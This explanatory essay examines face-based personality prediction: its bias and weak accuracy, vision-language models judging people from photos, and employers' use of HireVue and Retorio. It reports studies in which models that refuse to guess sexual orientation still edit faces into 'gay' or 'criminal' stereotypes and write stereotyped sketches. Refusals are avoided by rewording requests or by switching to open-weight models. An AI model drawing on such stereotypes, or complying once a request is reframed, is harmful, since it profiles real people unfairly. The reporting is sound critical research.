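On faces left out of the fitting, the model explained between half and four fifths of the variation in ratings for most attributes. It predicts what raters will think, not what a person is like, since the imaginary people in the images have no beliefs or character to detect. Peterson and colleagues say that such ratings reflect "systematic biases and stereotypes" that the raters share. They also used the model to alter photos of 50 real people, and new raters' impressions shifted as intended on nine of the ten attributes tested. This shows that people do use the cues the model found, but not that their impressions are correct. In a review, Sutherland and Young (2022) conclude that trait impressions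 from faces have at best limited accuracy.

Averaging many people's opinions cancels the quirks of individual raters but keeps whatever they have in common, including common prejudices. It also hides a lot of disagreement, since complex judgments of faces depend heavily on who is judging, according to *Face evaluation*. Chen and colleagues trained their network on votes about celebrities and ignored a celebrity's label on any dimension where 75% of voters or fewer agreed. This makes the labels more consistent without bringing them any closer to the celebrities' real personalities. Chen and colleagues warn against using their model for high-stakes decisions and list demographic bias among its risks.

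A score may not even reflect the impression it is named after. In *A Cautionary Note on Predicting Social Judgments from Faces*, Keles, Lin and Adolphs (2021) trained separate models on ratings of 183 white faces. In one test on new faces, their "trustworthy" model was better at predicting how feminine and how criminal people thought the faces looked than how trustworthy they looked. An employer who bought a trustworthiness score could therefore favour feminine faces without knowing it.

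The likely reason is that people base many different judgments on the same few cues. In *Personality judgments from everyday images of faces*, Sutherland, Rowley and colleagues (2015) found that raters' Big Five judgments of 1,000 varied photos relied mainly on broad signs of approachability, such as smiling. Someone who rarely smiles in photos could be rated lower on several traits at once.

### Why self-reports don't remove the problem

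Kachur and colleagues trained their personality networks on questionnaires, so the labels can't carry raters' prejudices. But the networks may not work as well for people unlike the mostly white, Russian-speaking volunteers. The system also has one network for men and one for women but none for non-binary people, who made up 28 of the 646 participants in Zhang and colleagues' study.

Anyone who scores unlabelled photos with such a system must first choose between the network for men and the one for women, and gender classification software often gets this wrong for some groups. In *My Kind of Woman* (2024), two free gender classifiers did worst on Black women labelled unattractive in the test data. InsightFace misclassified 44% of them and DeepFace 86%, though Amazon's commercial system was accurate across gender and attractiveness. A system that relied on DeepFace would send most of these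 women's photos to the network for men.

Kachur and colleagues also report that their software predicts extraversion and neuroticism significantly better for women than for men. Their published figures don't clearly support this. A standard test for the difference between two correlations gives

$$z=\frac{\operatorname{artanh}(0.266)-\operatorname{artanh}(0.187)}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{737}+\frac{1}{502}}}\approx 1.4$$

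for extraversion and about the same for neuroticism, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The software may work better for women, but it would take a larger test to show it.

A more basic difficulty is that people choose their own photos, partly to show others what kind of person they are. Suppose that women who consider themselves agreeable have learned to smile slightly in photos, while agreeable men have not. A network trained on women's photos would learn to associate a slight smile with agreeableness and give a low score to an agreeable woman with a straight face. Even if everyone described their own personality honestly, the network would still give lower scores to people who don't present themselves as others expect.

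The predicted traits seem to rest on a few broad signals. For women, they are also more closely linked to each other than the questionnaire scores are. Across the ten pairs of traits, the average size of the correlation was 0.30 in women's questionnaire scores and 0.43 in their predicted scores. For men it barely changed, from 0.29 to 0.31. The pattern in women resembles the halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait improves impressions of the others, but raters can't have caused it here and it doesn't fit every pair of traits. Whatever the cause, a woman whose photo gives her a low score for one trait is more likely to get a bad score for others than her own answers would justify.

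### Facial differences, disability and religious dress

There is little direct evidence on how trait models score people with facial differences, partly because researchers often remove unusual photos. In *The Effectiveness of Multi-Label Classification and Multi-Output Regression in Social Trait Recognition*, Farlessyost, Grant and colleagues (2021) began with about 6,300 photos from one collection. They discarded any in which software could not find all 68 points it uses to map a face, which left 2,009. They then marked 59 as unusable because hair, a hand or something else hid a key feature.

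Most of the discarded pictures were probably just badly cropped or taken at awkward angles. But the same rules could exclude someone with a missing eye or a face veil, and Kachur and colleagues also removed partly covered faces. The remaining training pictures include few or no such people, yet nothing stops a company from using the model to score them. Farlessyost and colleagues nevertheless suggest that their technology could help reduce bias in hiring.

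The evidence on disability mostly concerns simpler tasks than predicting personality. *Facial Analysis Systems and Down Syndrome* (2025) tested two commercial systems on gender recognition. Both were right for 85% of the pictures of men with Down syndrome, compared with 97% and 94% for other men. If software is less accurate for men with Down syndrome on something as visible as gender, there is little reason to trust its estimate of their conscientiousness. A model that relies on smiles could also give people with facial paralysis lower scores because they can't smile.

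### Do people grow to fit the prediction?

Treating people according to their looks could make a stereotype come true. If teachers and employers distrust someone's face, that person may get fewer chances to show they are reliable and have less reason to be. Their questionnaire answers would then match the stereotype, and a network trained on such answers would appear to have discovered a link between faces and character.

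Some parts of this loop have good support. Peterson and colleagues cite research linking facial impressions to election results and criminal sentences, so people do treat each other differently because of their looks. The evidence that this treatment changes personality is much weaker. Kachur and colleagues cite a 1998 study by Zebrowitz, Collins and Dutta that tracked people's appearance and personality over their lives. It found both self-fulfilling effects and "self-defeating" ones, in which people develop the opposite of the personality others expect from their faces. The study was observational, so something else may have influenced both appearance and personality.

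The low accuracy of first impressions is another reason to doubt that the loop is strong. If decades of being judged by their faces reliably made adults match those judgments, strangers' ratings should agree with self-reports much better than they do, unless self-fulfilling and self-defeating effects roughly cancel out. Automated scores could have a larger effect than strangers' impressions if many employers used the same software, but that is speculation so far.

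### Equal averages, unequal treatment

A common remedy for group bias is to adjust the scores until every group has the same average. If person $i$ belongs to group $g$, the adjusted score is

$$s_i'=s_i-\bar{s}_g+\bar{s}$$

where $\bar{s}_g$ is the group's average and $\bar{s}$ is everyone's. If raters consistently prefer white people to Black people, this removes the average gap, and it brings the groups' chances of passing a fixed cut-off closer together. For someone who insists on using the scores, that is better than leaving a known gap alone.

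But the adjustment adds or subtracts the same number of points for everyone in a group, so their order within the group stays the same. If the model favours attractive women over other women, it still does so afterwards. The same goes for a preference for people who smile, or for those with expensive phones and good lighting.

The scores can also be less accurate for one group than for another. *Analysis of Bias in Deep Learning Facial Beauty Regressors* (2025) describes a beauty-scoring model whose average scores for Asian and white faces were almost the same, at 0.593 and 0.588. However, its average error was 0.072 for Asian faces and 0.038 for white faces.

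The employer in the earlier example, who picks 200 of every 1,000 applicants by personality score, might have 1,000 applicants from each of two such groups. The scores might have the same average and spread in both groups, but a correlation with real conscientiousness of 0.36 in the first and 0.10 in the second. If all the scores follow a bell curve, the employer would again pick about 72 of the 200 most conscientious people in the first group, but only 48 in the second, where chance alone would give 40. Both groups would get the same number of jobs, but a conscientious person in the second group would have a much lower chance of getting one.

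Averages can also hide opposite biases. The ChaLearn raters tended to prefer older men and younger women, so old and young people could have similar average scores even though older women were rated lower than younger women. The gap between Black and white people's interview scores was also much larger among women than among men, so a single adjustment for all Black people would be too small for the women and too large for the men.

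Adjusting for smaller groups would help, but there is soon too little data to do it. Only 204 of the 345,000 ChaLearn pairs could be used to compare an Asian man with a Black man on the interview question. The method also requires someone to record each person's gender and ethnicity, or software to guess them, which means making further inferences about people who may never have agreed to the original ones.

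## What do general-purpose AI models do when asked to judge a person from a photo?

Kachur and colleagues needed thousands of volunteers and nine days of training to build a network that scores faces. Now anyone can upload a photo to an assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini and ask what the person in it is like. The assistant uses a vision-language model, which turns the picture into numbers, processes them together with the question and writes an answer. Nobody has to train it on labelled faces first, because it has already learned associations between pictures and words, including stereotypes, from a huge amount of material.

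A general-purpose model can outperform a specialised one. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Eye of Sherlock Holmes*, had both kinds estimate people's ages from personal photos, and the general model scored 70% to the specialised model's 56%. The comparison somewhat favoured the general model, because the specialised model needs a face and most of the photos did not show the face directly.

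### Refusing to guess, agreeing to draw

*Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026) tested a small OpenAI image model (GPT for short) and one of Google's Gemini models on 1,002 faces from three collections. The faces were AI-generated because real people had not agreed to have their pictures altered to look gay or criminal.

The researchers asked both models whether the person in each of 150 of the faces was gay or straight, and both consistently refused to answer. When shown two faces and asked who was more likely to be gay, Gemini refused 92% of the time and GPT 91%. At least one refusal still more or less answered the question by saying that the second face had features "often associated with the LGBTQ community".

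Next, the researchers asked the models to make each face look Hispanic, Asian, Black or white, and either gay or straight, for a total of eight requests per face and 8,016 per model. They told the models not to add flags, symbols or extra people, because in a pilot the models had added rainbow pins and romantic partners. Gemini refused five requests. GPT refused 1,896, or 24%, with rates from 17% to 30% depending on the photo collection. It refused requests for "gay" faces more often than "straight" ones, and for Asian and Hispanic faces more often than Black and white ones. It sometimes refused a request but carried out the identical one on another try.

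To check whether the edits followed a pattern, Datta and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the "gay" pictures from the "straight" ones. The classifiers were right 83% to 88% of the time, compared with 50% to 53% when both sets came from the same kind of request. Accuracy was still 85% when the researchers cropped the pictures to the face. Expression explained some of the classifiers' success, since accuracy on a sample of GPT's pictures fell to 72% when the researchers kept only fairly neutral faces. The classifiers relied mostly on hair and skin, and hair mattered far more for female-looking faces than for male-looking ones.

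None of this is evidence about what gay people look like, and it isn't very surprising, because a model that carries out such a request has to change something. The follow-up experiment is more worrying, because a model that refuses to guess someone's orientation can still write them a life story based on the same stereotype. The researchers gave the models the edited faces without mentioning the edits and asked for a short sketch of each person as a character in a novel. Across 28,472 sketches, the "gay" faces more often became people in fashion or theatre, and the "straight" ones more often played soccer.

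The pattern seems to extend to real people. With 100 real faces, GPT refused 21% of the edits and Gemini 3%. The main tests ended in January 2026, and informal repeats as late as August gave consistent results. In March, however, the web version of GPT refused such edits, while Gemini's still made them. Datta and colleagues expect that newer versions may not have the problem.

In the tests on criminality, refusals seemed to depend heavily on wording. The researchers first asked for a face with or without a criminal record. GPT refused 79% of the requests for a Black person with a record, but 17% of those for a Black person without one. Classifiers could tell the resulting pictures apart about 97% of the time, but many of the "criminals" stood in front of mugshot backgrounds or held police placards, so the researchers added an instruction to leave these out. With that wording, or when asked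 for a character in a thriller, both models complied more than 97% of the time, even though they were still drawing someone who looked like a criminal. Classifiers told these pictures apart with 71% to 87% accuracy, though the margins of error were around 12 points.

### The person or the room

People rarely post a bare face, and much of what a model infers comes from the rest of the picture. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Pervasive Blind Spot*, collected 508 everyday videos from 58 people in China and compared several models with 60 human judges. They also hid objects in the videos, including the person, to see how accuracy changed. These are the results for Alibaba's qwen-vl-max, their default model:

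| Attribute | Model accuracy | Model answered "unknown" | Human accuracy | Effect of hiding the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 79% | 26% | 67% | -5.0 points |
| Age | 50% | 19% | 56% | -5.9 points |
| Occupation | 35% | 24% | 30% | -7.2 points |
| Marital status | 67% | 63% | 48% | not significant |
| Location | 37% | 26% | 31% | not significant |
| Education | 36% | 29% | 38% | not significant |
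| Income | 18% | 26% | 23% | not significant |

For the last four attributes, the model seems to have relied almost entirely on the surroundings. Hiding televisions, for instance, lowered its accuracy on income by 5 points. Even for the first three, hiding the face may have caused only part of the drop, because hiding a person also hides their clothes and build.

Zhang and colleagues overstate the models' abilities when they call them "superhuman". They compare the human judges with whichever model did best on each attribute, and some of the best scores came from models that rarely answered. GPT-4o mini gave an answer about occupation in only 3.5% of cases, and 77% of those answers were right. The human judges could also say "unknown" but almost never did, except about location. The model in the table beat the human judges on four of the seven attributes.

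A model's explanations are not a reliable check on how it makes its guesses. One model listed mobile phones as a large contributor to its guesses about location, but hiding the phones made those guesses 8.6 points more accurate.

Other tests also find that some attributes are much easier to infer than others. In *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025), which uses invented social media profiles, adding images to the text raised the models' average score for age from 7 to 44, but no model scored above 6 for income. *MultiPriv* (2025) covers more than 50 models and concludes that the main risk comes from models reasoning about details, not just perceiving them.

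AI models can also infer where a photo was taken. Jin, Li and Sun (2026) found in *VeilLens* that Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview could locate 40% of test photos to within 500 metres. This fell to 15% when their software edited out the revealing details before the photo was shared. Blurring only the face would leave most of those details in place.

### Personality is harder

Liu and colleagues had 251 volunteers each supply ten photos and report twelve facts about themselves, including their Myers-Briggs type. Given a single well-written prompt, four leading models scored 54 to 59 out of 100 on personality type, lower than for any other fact. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the four, also graded the answers, in steps of 25 points. If each step corresponds to one of the four letters in a type, random guessing would average 50.

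A more elaborate system raised the best score to 70. But the volunteers had chosen photos that subtly reflected the facts in question, and the team had checked that they did. Some people had also substituted similar public pictures for their own. An ordinary photo album would probably reveal less.

Matching strangers' impressions is a different task. In *Perception or Prejudice*, Kang, Yan and colleagues (2026) examined what models base these matches on. They had 27 models rate the people in 1,104 ChaLearn clips and answer questions about the behaviour behind the ratings, such as when a telling expression appeared. When a model's ratings counted as correct, it still got too many of these questions wrong 51% of the time. The figure was about 15% for the best commercial models. Kang and colleagues call this the "prejudice rate", but a model could also get the questions wrong because it is bad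 at locating events in a video.

In July 2026, Chen and colleagues presented GlanceFace, a network they trained on votes about celebrities' personality types. It works from the face alone, with extra input from an open-weight vision-language model, which anyone can download. The training set contained 568,675 pictures from four older collections, including the withdrawn VGGFace2 and a version of MS-Celeb-1M.

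Given all the available photos of each of 216 test celebrities, GlanceFace matched the voters' choice among sixteen types for 57 of them, or 26%. Given single photos, it matched 19% of the time. Random guessing would match 6% of the time, but that baseline is too low because some types are more common than others. A standard face network trained on the same labels matched the voters' choice for 41 people. Without the vision-language input, GlanceFace matched only six fewer people, so the general-purpose model contributed little.

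GlanceFace also averaged 71% on the four either-or choices that make up a type. This looks better than it is. On sensing versus intuition, for example, it was right 77% of the time, which means 50 errors. Its F1 score, another measure of accuracy, was 0.858. If $T$ is the number of people it correctly placed on the side that F1 tracks, then

$$F_1=\frac{2T}{2T+50}=0.858\quad\Rightarrow\quad T\approx 151$$

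At least 151 of the 216 people were therefore on the same side, and a program that assigned everyone to that side would be right at least 70% of the time. The average AUC, which uneven group sizes don't inflate, was 0.74. GlanceFace therefore predicts how voters see celebrities better than chance, but not as well as the headline accuracy suggests.

Chen and colleagues intend their work for robots that adapt their greeting to a new user. They warn against high-stakes use and call for consent, fairness checks and human oversight. They have also put the code and dataset online, so others can easily use them without following the warning.

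### What the developers' rules say

OpenAI's usage policies, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks AI companies' terms, ban customers from evaluating or classifying people based on their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data, including by profiling them or inferring sensitive attributes. Read plainly, this covers inferring a Big Five personality score from a portrait. The policies also ban predicting crime solely from someone's personal traits. OpenAI's help page *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* has a narrower rule on biometric data, which lists race, political opinions, religion and sexual orientation, among other traits, but not personality.

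The usage policy of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids discriminatory practices based on protected attributes such as race and sexual orientation. It also bars customers from misusing biometric data or collecting it without permission, according to ConductAtlas' *Prohibition on Privacy and Identity Rights Violations*. Anthropic's *Using agents according to our Usage Policy* prohibits using AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, to build profiles based on protected attributes or sensitive characteristics. Anthropic's *Usage Policy update* keeps the restrictions on profiling and biometric monitoring in law enforcement. None of these clauses mentions personality, so it is less clear whether they cover scoring the personality of someone who agreed to it.

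In a test by Datta and colleagues, Google's Gemini would not name a person's sexual orientation but would almost always depict one in an image.

A usage policy binds customers but works only if the company notices a breach, while a model's refusal blocks the request, at least on that attempt.

### Do refusals protect anyone?

Someone who gets a refusal can try an open-weight model. Datta and colleagues repeated their edits with one from Alibaba's Qwen family, and it refused none of them. Classifiers told its "gay" and "straight" faces apart 84% to 90% of the time, but its "criminal" and "innocent" faces only 54% and 61% of the time. A model that never refuses therefore does not necessarily draw stronger stereotypes.

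Some open-weight models do refuse. *VISTA* (2026) compares how six models responded to questions about people in photos. Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Vision refused 49% to 65% of the time, depending on the person's ethnic group, and an older Qwen model refused 35% to 51% of the time. Both refused most often when the photo showed an Asian person. Three other open-weight models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group, so a person who wants an answer can use one of those instead.

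Neither cost nor quality is much of an obstacle to using open-weight models. Hrynenko, Baranouskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Which Private Attributes Do VLMs Agree On and Predict Well?*, used three of them on a single consumer graphics card to check 8,000 photos for 67 private attributes. They asked only whether each attribute was visible, and the models still made odd mistakes, such as marking gender as visible in statues and dolls. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, two open-weight models in the more elaborate system averaged 76 and 79 over all twelve attributes, close to the 80 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet got from a single prompt.

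Refusals probably protect people from casual curiosity, for example from a colleague who would ask a chatbot but wouldn't install a model. They are unlikely to stop a company that employs a programmer who could install one.

Refusals also don't prevent judgments that nobody asked for. *Guardrail-Agnostic Societal Bias Evaluation in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which a photo served only as background information about the user, and the request was for something unrelated, such as a story. No model refused, and the jobs in GPT-4o's stories differed by the gender of the person in the photo.

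## What happens when employers use face-based personality scores?

Applicants may flatter themselves on an employer's personality questionnaire. A score based on a photo would avoid that problem, but it would be useful only if it helped predict how people fare at work. Guenzel and colleagues looked for evidence of this in the LinkedIn photos of business-school graduates.

### The "Photo Big 5" and pay

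The researchers started with 235,930 people who had finished a full-time MBA at one of 110 American business schools between 2000 and 2023. They had profile photos for 146,326 of them. The Kachur team's updated model, which draws on data from 128,453 people, could score 109,555 of the photos, and 96,909 of the graduates with scores had taken a first job in the United States. The researchers call the scores the "Photo Big 5".

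They then fitted an equation for pay, separately for men and women:

$$\ln(\text{pay})=\alpha+\beta_1A+\beta_2C+\beta_3E+\beta_4N+\beta_5O+\text{controls}+\varepsilon$$

The capital letters are the photo scores for agreeableness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and openness. Adding up the five weighted scores gives each graduate a predicted pay level, and the fifth of graduates with the highest predictions have what the researchers call the most "desirable" personalities. "Desirable" here only means associated with higher pay in this sample. In the March 2025 draft, the gap in first pay between the top and bottom fifths depends heavily on the controls:

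| What the equation takes into account | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Graduation year | 8.4% | 11.8% |
| Also race | 10.9% | 11.5% |
| Also attractiveness and photo features | 4.6% | 8.6% |
| Also age at graduation | 4.8% | 6.2% |
| Also business school | 4.3% | 4.7% |

The photo features include blur, glasses, facial expression and apparent age, and other software rated attractiveness. Controlling for these removes more than half the gap for men. Much of what looked like personality therefore overlaps with things any recruiter can see at a glance.

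The weight on each trait also depends on the outcome. Extraversion is associated with higher pay but a lower-ranked school. Conscientiousness is associated with faster pay growth over the next five years for men and slower growth for women. An employer who wanted to hire for a "desirable" personality would have to choose an outcome first, and the desirable traits would differ for men and women.

Even the 8.4% gap is small next to the ordinary spread of salaries. If the predictions are bell-shaped, the averages of the top and bottom fifths lie 2.8 standard deviations apart. The middle half of the men earned between $89,009 and $178,774, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.52 in the logarithm of pay. The share of the variation in men's pay that the scores account for is then roughly

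$$R^2\approx\left(\frac{0.084/2.8}{0.52}\right)^2\approx 0.003$$

or 0.3%. For women it is about 0.7%, and with all the controls it falls to around 0.1% for both. Given two random graduates of the same sex, the scores would pick out the better-paid one 52% or 53% of the time.

Guenzel and colleagues accept that most of the variation remains unexplained, but reply that the same is true of school rank, which employers use anyway. They also note that 4.3% is more than the 3.5% pay gap between Black and white men in the sample, and that 4.7% is about two thirds of the gap between Black and white women. These comparisons make the scores' effect look larger because they compare the difference between the two ends of one scale with the difference between the averages of two whole groups. The comparison with beauty has a similar problem. In the draft, they call the effect of attractiveness on men's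 pay much smaller, at 1.4%, but that figure is for one standard deviation. Over the 2.8 standard deviations used for the personality scores, it would be 3.9%, nearly as large as the scores' effect.

### What the link with pay can't show

Revelio Labs, the workforce data company that supplied the profiles, estimated the graduates' pay from job title, employer, location, experience and seniority. Two people with the same title at the same firm will usually get similar estimates, so the study can't show that the one with the better score earns more. At most, it shows that people with certain photos hold jobs that tend to pay well.

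It doesn't show that personality is the reason, either. Gizmodo's *We're Doing AI Phrenology Again* objects that nobody in the LinkedIn sample took a personality test. That is a fair criticism of the main sample, but slides from a talk by Guenzel and colleagues report a check on 544 men and 380 women from top MBA programmes who had answered a survey. The photo scores correlated with the survey scores at 0.166 on average for men and 0.186 for women. Both correlations are weaker than the 0.243 Kachur and colleagues got from their own volunteers. At that strength, the photo scores would put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 55% or 56% of the time.

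A simpler explanation for the link with pay is that recruiters look at faces too. If they offer better jobs to people who look friendly and competent, software that detects the same look will predict pay, whether or not it detects personality. Controlling for attractiveness removes only part of this effect, since a face can look dependable without being beautiful. In that case, an employer who hired by the score would be automating the recruiters' favouritism.

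Success may also improve the photo, because someone with a good salary can pay for a good portrait. The men were 30 on average when they graduated but looked 34 in their pictures, so many of the photos were probably taken well after the first job.

Guenzel and colleagues tested whether the scores are just a stand-in for ability by controlling for grades and admission test scores in a smaller group from top schools. The pay gap between the top and bottom fifths stayed at 22% for men and about 16% for women. The women's figure means very little because there were only 217 women, none of the five traits had a clear effect, and the weights came from the same people they were used to rank. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that random scores would produce a gap of around 15%. The men's result, from 883 people, is somewhat better evidence.

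Employers may be more interested in the result on staff turnover, which doesn't rely on estimated pay. With the scores now weighted to fit job tenure, men in the top fifth stayed at their first employer 20% longer than men in the bottom fifth. For women, the difference was 37%. But a person who stops updating LinkedIn keeps an old photo and also appears never to have left their job. The researchers controlled for blur and apparent age, which should remove some of this effect, though perhaps not all of it.

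### The researchers' case, and their objection

Guenzel and colleagues think face-based scores are valuable mainly for research. Personality surveys tend to be small, and job applicants can game them. A web search for "Pymetrics walkthrough" brings up instructions for producing a desirable profile in a test that MBA employers commonly use. Photos are available for far more people, and the scores barely correlate with grades, so they add information that a transcript lacks. The scores are also fairly stable. For 273 graduates, a LinkedIn photo and a school directory photo taken on average about eight years earlier gave similar scores.

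The argument that photo scores are hard to game holds only while few employers use them. Guenzel and colleagues concede that wide adoption could lead people to edit their pictures or even have cosmetic surgery. Editing a portrait is also easier than faking a personality throughout a long questionnaire.

In the 2026 version, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Guenzel and colleagues add the finding that people tend to enter occupations that value their traits, and earn more when their traits match the job. An employer could use this to assign people to jobs as well as to rank them. It would still need to know whether the match reflects personality or a recruiter's idea of what someone in that job looks like.

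The researchers say they don't advocate using the scores to screen applicants. They worry less about discrimination by race or gender, since a firm can program its software to produce equal outcomes across groups (though some individuals lose out, as the adjustment of group averages shows). They find it harder to justify rejecting one white man rather than another because of the shape of his face. They think this violates his autonomy and weakens his reason to improve. If a disorganised man has taught himself to be reliable, a reference or a work sample would show it, but his face might not.

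This is a good objection, and it would still hold if the software became much more accurate. However, it depends on the software using features that people can't easily change. If the software uses lighting or glasses instead, applicants can respond, but only by taking better photos.

### HireVue gives up on faces

Employers had started buying facial assessments well before this study. HireVue, a Utah company, has applicants record video answers to set questions, and its software can rate their suitability for the job. By early 2021 the company had hosted more than 19 million video interviews for over 700 customers, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. Until 2020 the software also analysed facial movements, such as smiles and furrowed brows. Emotion recognition relies on the same movements, but HireVue claimed to measure lasting qualities with them, including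 "psychological traits" and "social aptitudes".

In November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, complained to the Federal Trade Commission about HireVue, a company whose software scored job candidates. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company had said that facial expressions made up 10% to 30% of a candidate's score. Candidates could not see their scores or find out how the software had calculated them.

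EPIC's main charges against HireVue were deception and unfairness. It called HireVue's denial that it used facial recognition deceptive because the FTC's definition of that term covers software that analyses expressions. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019) shows that the denial referred to identifying people, so it may have been true in the narrower sense of the term. The unfairness charge seems stronger, because hundreds of large employers used the assessments and applicants had no way to opt out or challenge a result.

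HireVue dropped facial analysis in March 2020 and announced this in January 2021. It said it did so because faces added little to its models' predictions. Its chief data scientist told Kahn (*HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit*, 2021) that nonverbal data contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power in most cases, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. The chief executive said the added predictive power wasn't worth the concern that facial analysis caused.

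The two sets of figures can both be true because one measures how much weight a model gives to facial expressions and the other measures how much accuracy it loses without them. If applicants who give warm answers also smile, a model can put 20% of its weight on the smile and still predict almost as well without it. But an applicant who gave a warm answer with a still face, perhaps because their culture has different habits of expression, would have lost points under the old system, and HireVue's own research suggests that scoring faces did little to improve predictions for employers.

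An outside audit, released with the announcement, found that HireVue's assessments "work as advertised" on fairness. It covered one ready-made assessment for early-career applicants, and SHRM reports that it was not a comprehensive audit of the company's algorithms. The auditors advised investigating possible bias against some accents. They also found that minority candidates more often gave very short answers, which were difficult for the software to score and went to human reviewers.

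EPIC (2021) objected that HireVue would keep analysing speech and intonation, which carry similar risks. HireVue said that pauses and tone were small factors and that it mainly assessed a transcript of the answers.

In the software's defence, Kahn writes that human interviewers are poor judges too, so the alternative isn't a rational and fair process. That is a good argument for asking everyone the same questions and scoring the answers consistently, but it doesn't support facial analysis. HireVue removed facial analysis and kept the standard questions and consistent scoring.

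### Glasses, a headscarf and a bookshelf

The German startup Retorio went further than HireVue by scoring applicants' Big Five traits from short videos. In 2021, journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster BR had an actress record videos with changes to her appearance. Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that the software rated her less conscientious when she wore glasses and much less neurotic when she wore a headscarf. Changing the background, for instance by adding a bookshelf, also changed her scores.

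Putting on glasses doesn't change a person's conscientiousness, so at least one of the woman's two scores must be wrong. The test is convincing because it compares her with herself, whereas score differences between people could reflect real differences in personality. It doesn't show how large the effect would be for a typical applicant. The headscarf improved one of her scores, but employers shouldn't rate applicants on religious dress, even when it helps them.

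Retorio responded by comparing the assessment to a normal job interview. One of its customers made a similar point in an article reproduced on downes.ca, asking whether people are better or worse judges of character. The comparison is partly reasonable, because human interviewers also notice glasses and bookshelves, but employers buy such software to improve on interviewers' snap judgments and gain little if it only repeats them.

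The software seems to have used the whole frame. Kachur and colleagues crop their pictures to the face, so a bookshelf in the background should have little effect on their scores, but glasses or lighting could still change them.

### A video interview as a lie detector

Brendan Baker applied for a supply chain job with the pharmacy chain CVS in Massachusetts in January 2021. He did a HireVue interview and was not hired. He later sued under a state law that bars employers from giving applicants lie detector tests. The law's definition of these tests includes any device used to assess a person's honesty.

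Baker's *Second Amended Class Action Complaint* (2023) argues that the interview fits that definition. HireVue candidates might be asked "What does integrity mean to you?" or what they would do about a colleague who falsified reports. The complaint alleges that HireVue sent the videos to Affectiva, a company whose software tracks expressions such as contempt, fear and smirks. HireVue's marketing helped his case, because a post on its website had suggested that video interviews could help employers "scale your lie detection", and its description of a conscientious employee mentioned "an innate sense of integrity and honor".

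Under such a broad definition, a vendor takes a legal risk if it sells conscientiousness scores and advertises them as a guide to integrity. It would be much harder to argue that an extraversion score is a lie detector.

It is unclear whether software analysed Baker's face, though a trial might have settled this. His interview took place about ten months after HireVue says it stopped using visual analysis. However, *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), HireVue's announcement, says that the company removed visual analysis from its "new assessment models", so older models still in use may have kept it.

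There was no trial, so no court decided whether an AI-scored interview is a lie detector test. New England Biz Law Update's *Federal judge allows lawsuit against CVS to proceed* (2024) reports that Judge Patti Saris refused to dismiss the case, and HR Dive reports that a filing of 17 July 2024 announced a tentative settlement. CVS's motion to dismiss had challenged a separate claim, that its application forms lacked a legally required notice about lie detectors. Jones Day's *Lie Detector Notice Requirement Spawns Suits in Massachusetts* (2024) reports that the plaintiff's law firm soon sued two more retailers over the missing notice, and Morgan Lewis' *Class Action Litigation Over Massachusetts Lie Detector Statute Surges* (2025) describes a growing number of such cases. An employer can avoid these notice claims by adding two sentences to its application form, without changing how it assesses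 applicants.

### Who still scores faces in 2026?

At least two companies still advertise Big Five scores that draw on people's faces, though neither clearly sells them for choosing among job applicants.

Retorio now sells training in which employees practise sales calls or difficult conversations with a simulated customer. Retorio says its software gives feedback based on their facial expressions, voice, body language and choice of words. Retorio's *Navigating AI Coaching Compliance* says the feedback includes measures based on the Big Five, and that the AI is "completely blind" to gender, age and ethnicity. Leaving out labels for these traits doesn't make software blind to them, because networks trained only to match faces still pick up gender. Retorio's *The AI Act* says the software checks for expressions such as a smile but doesn't recognise emotions.

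Retorio's *AI Coaching Platform* justifies the use of video by stating that communication is 55% visual, 38% vocal and 7% words. It claims this makes Retorio's models up to 14 times as powerful as purely verbal ones, a figure that appears to be 100 divided by 7. The percentages come from 1960s experiments on how people judge a speaker's feelings, and don't apply to communication in general. HireVue compared real interviews with job outcomes and found that nonverbal data added almost nothing.

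Face-based personality scores are less harmful in coaching than in hiring, because an employee with a bad score has to do some extra practice but doesn't lose the job. This holds only if managers don't see the scores or use them to decide on promotions.

Imentiv's *Analyze Video Emotions* offers Big Five analysis from facial expressions and vocal cues in any video a customer supplies, so a recruiter could upload an interview. Research aimed at hiring also continues. *Assessing personality traits and interview performance from asynchronous video interviews*, a 2025 conference paper, summarises a competition on this task.

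Guenzel and colleagues write of the "growing use" of face-based personality measures in industry screening. They may be right, but the public examples don't establish it, and nobody seems to have a reliable count. HireVue, which was the best-known vendor, has stopped, and Retorio has moved its main business elsewhere. But employers have little reason to announce that they score photos, and one that uses a general-purpose AI model doesn't need a specialist vendor.

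### Can an applicant say no?

Baker says in his complaint that he would have refused the interview had he known it was a lie detector test. Refusing would probably have ended his application, since he also says that CVS gave candidates no chance to opt out. Someone who needs work will tick a consent box even if they mind having their face scored, so the tick is weak evidence that they don't mind.

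Employers lose almost nothing by asking for this kind of consent, because the applicant is the one harmed by a refusal. For the same reason, HireVue risked little by supporting an Illinois law that requires applicants' consent before AI analyses their videos.

Making the analysis optional gives applicants only limited protection. If nearly everyone agrees, the few who refuse will stand out, and a recruiter may wonder what they are hiding. Applicants can foresee this and agree just to avoid suspicion. They also can't judge what they are agreeing to if the scoring method is secret, and EPIC argued that HireVue's was, in some cases even from HireVue itself.

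An employer may score candidates' profile photos without asking them. Candidates can then refuse only by removing their photos before anyone scores them. Among the MBA graduates, 38% had no photo available in the data. A firm that ranked candidates by photo score would have to decide what to do with such people, and it would be easiest to skip them.

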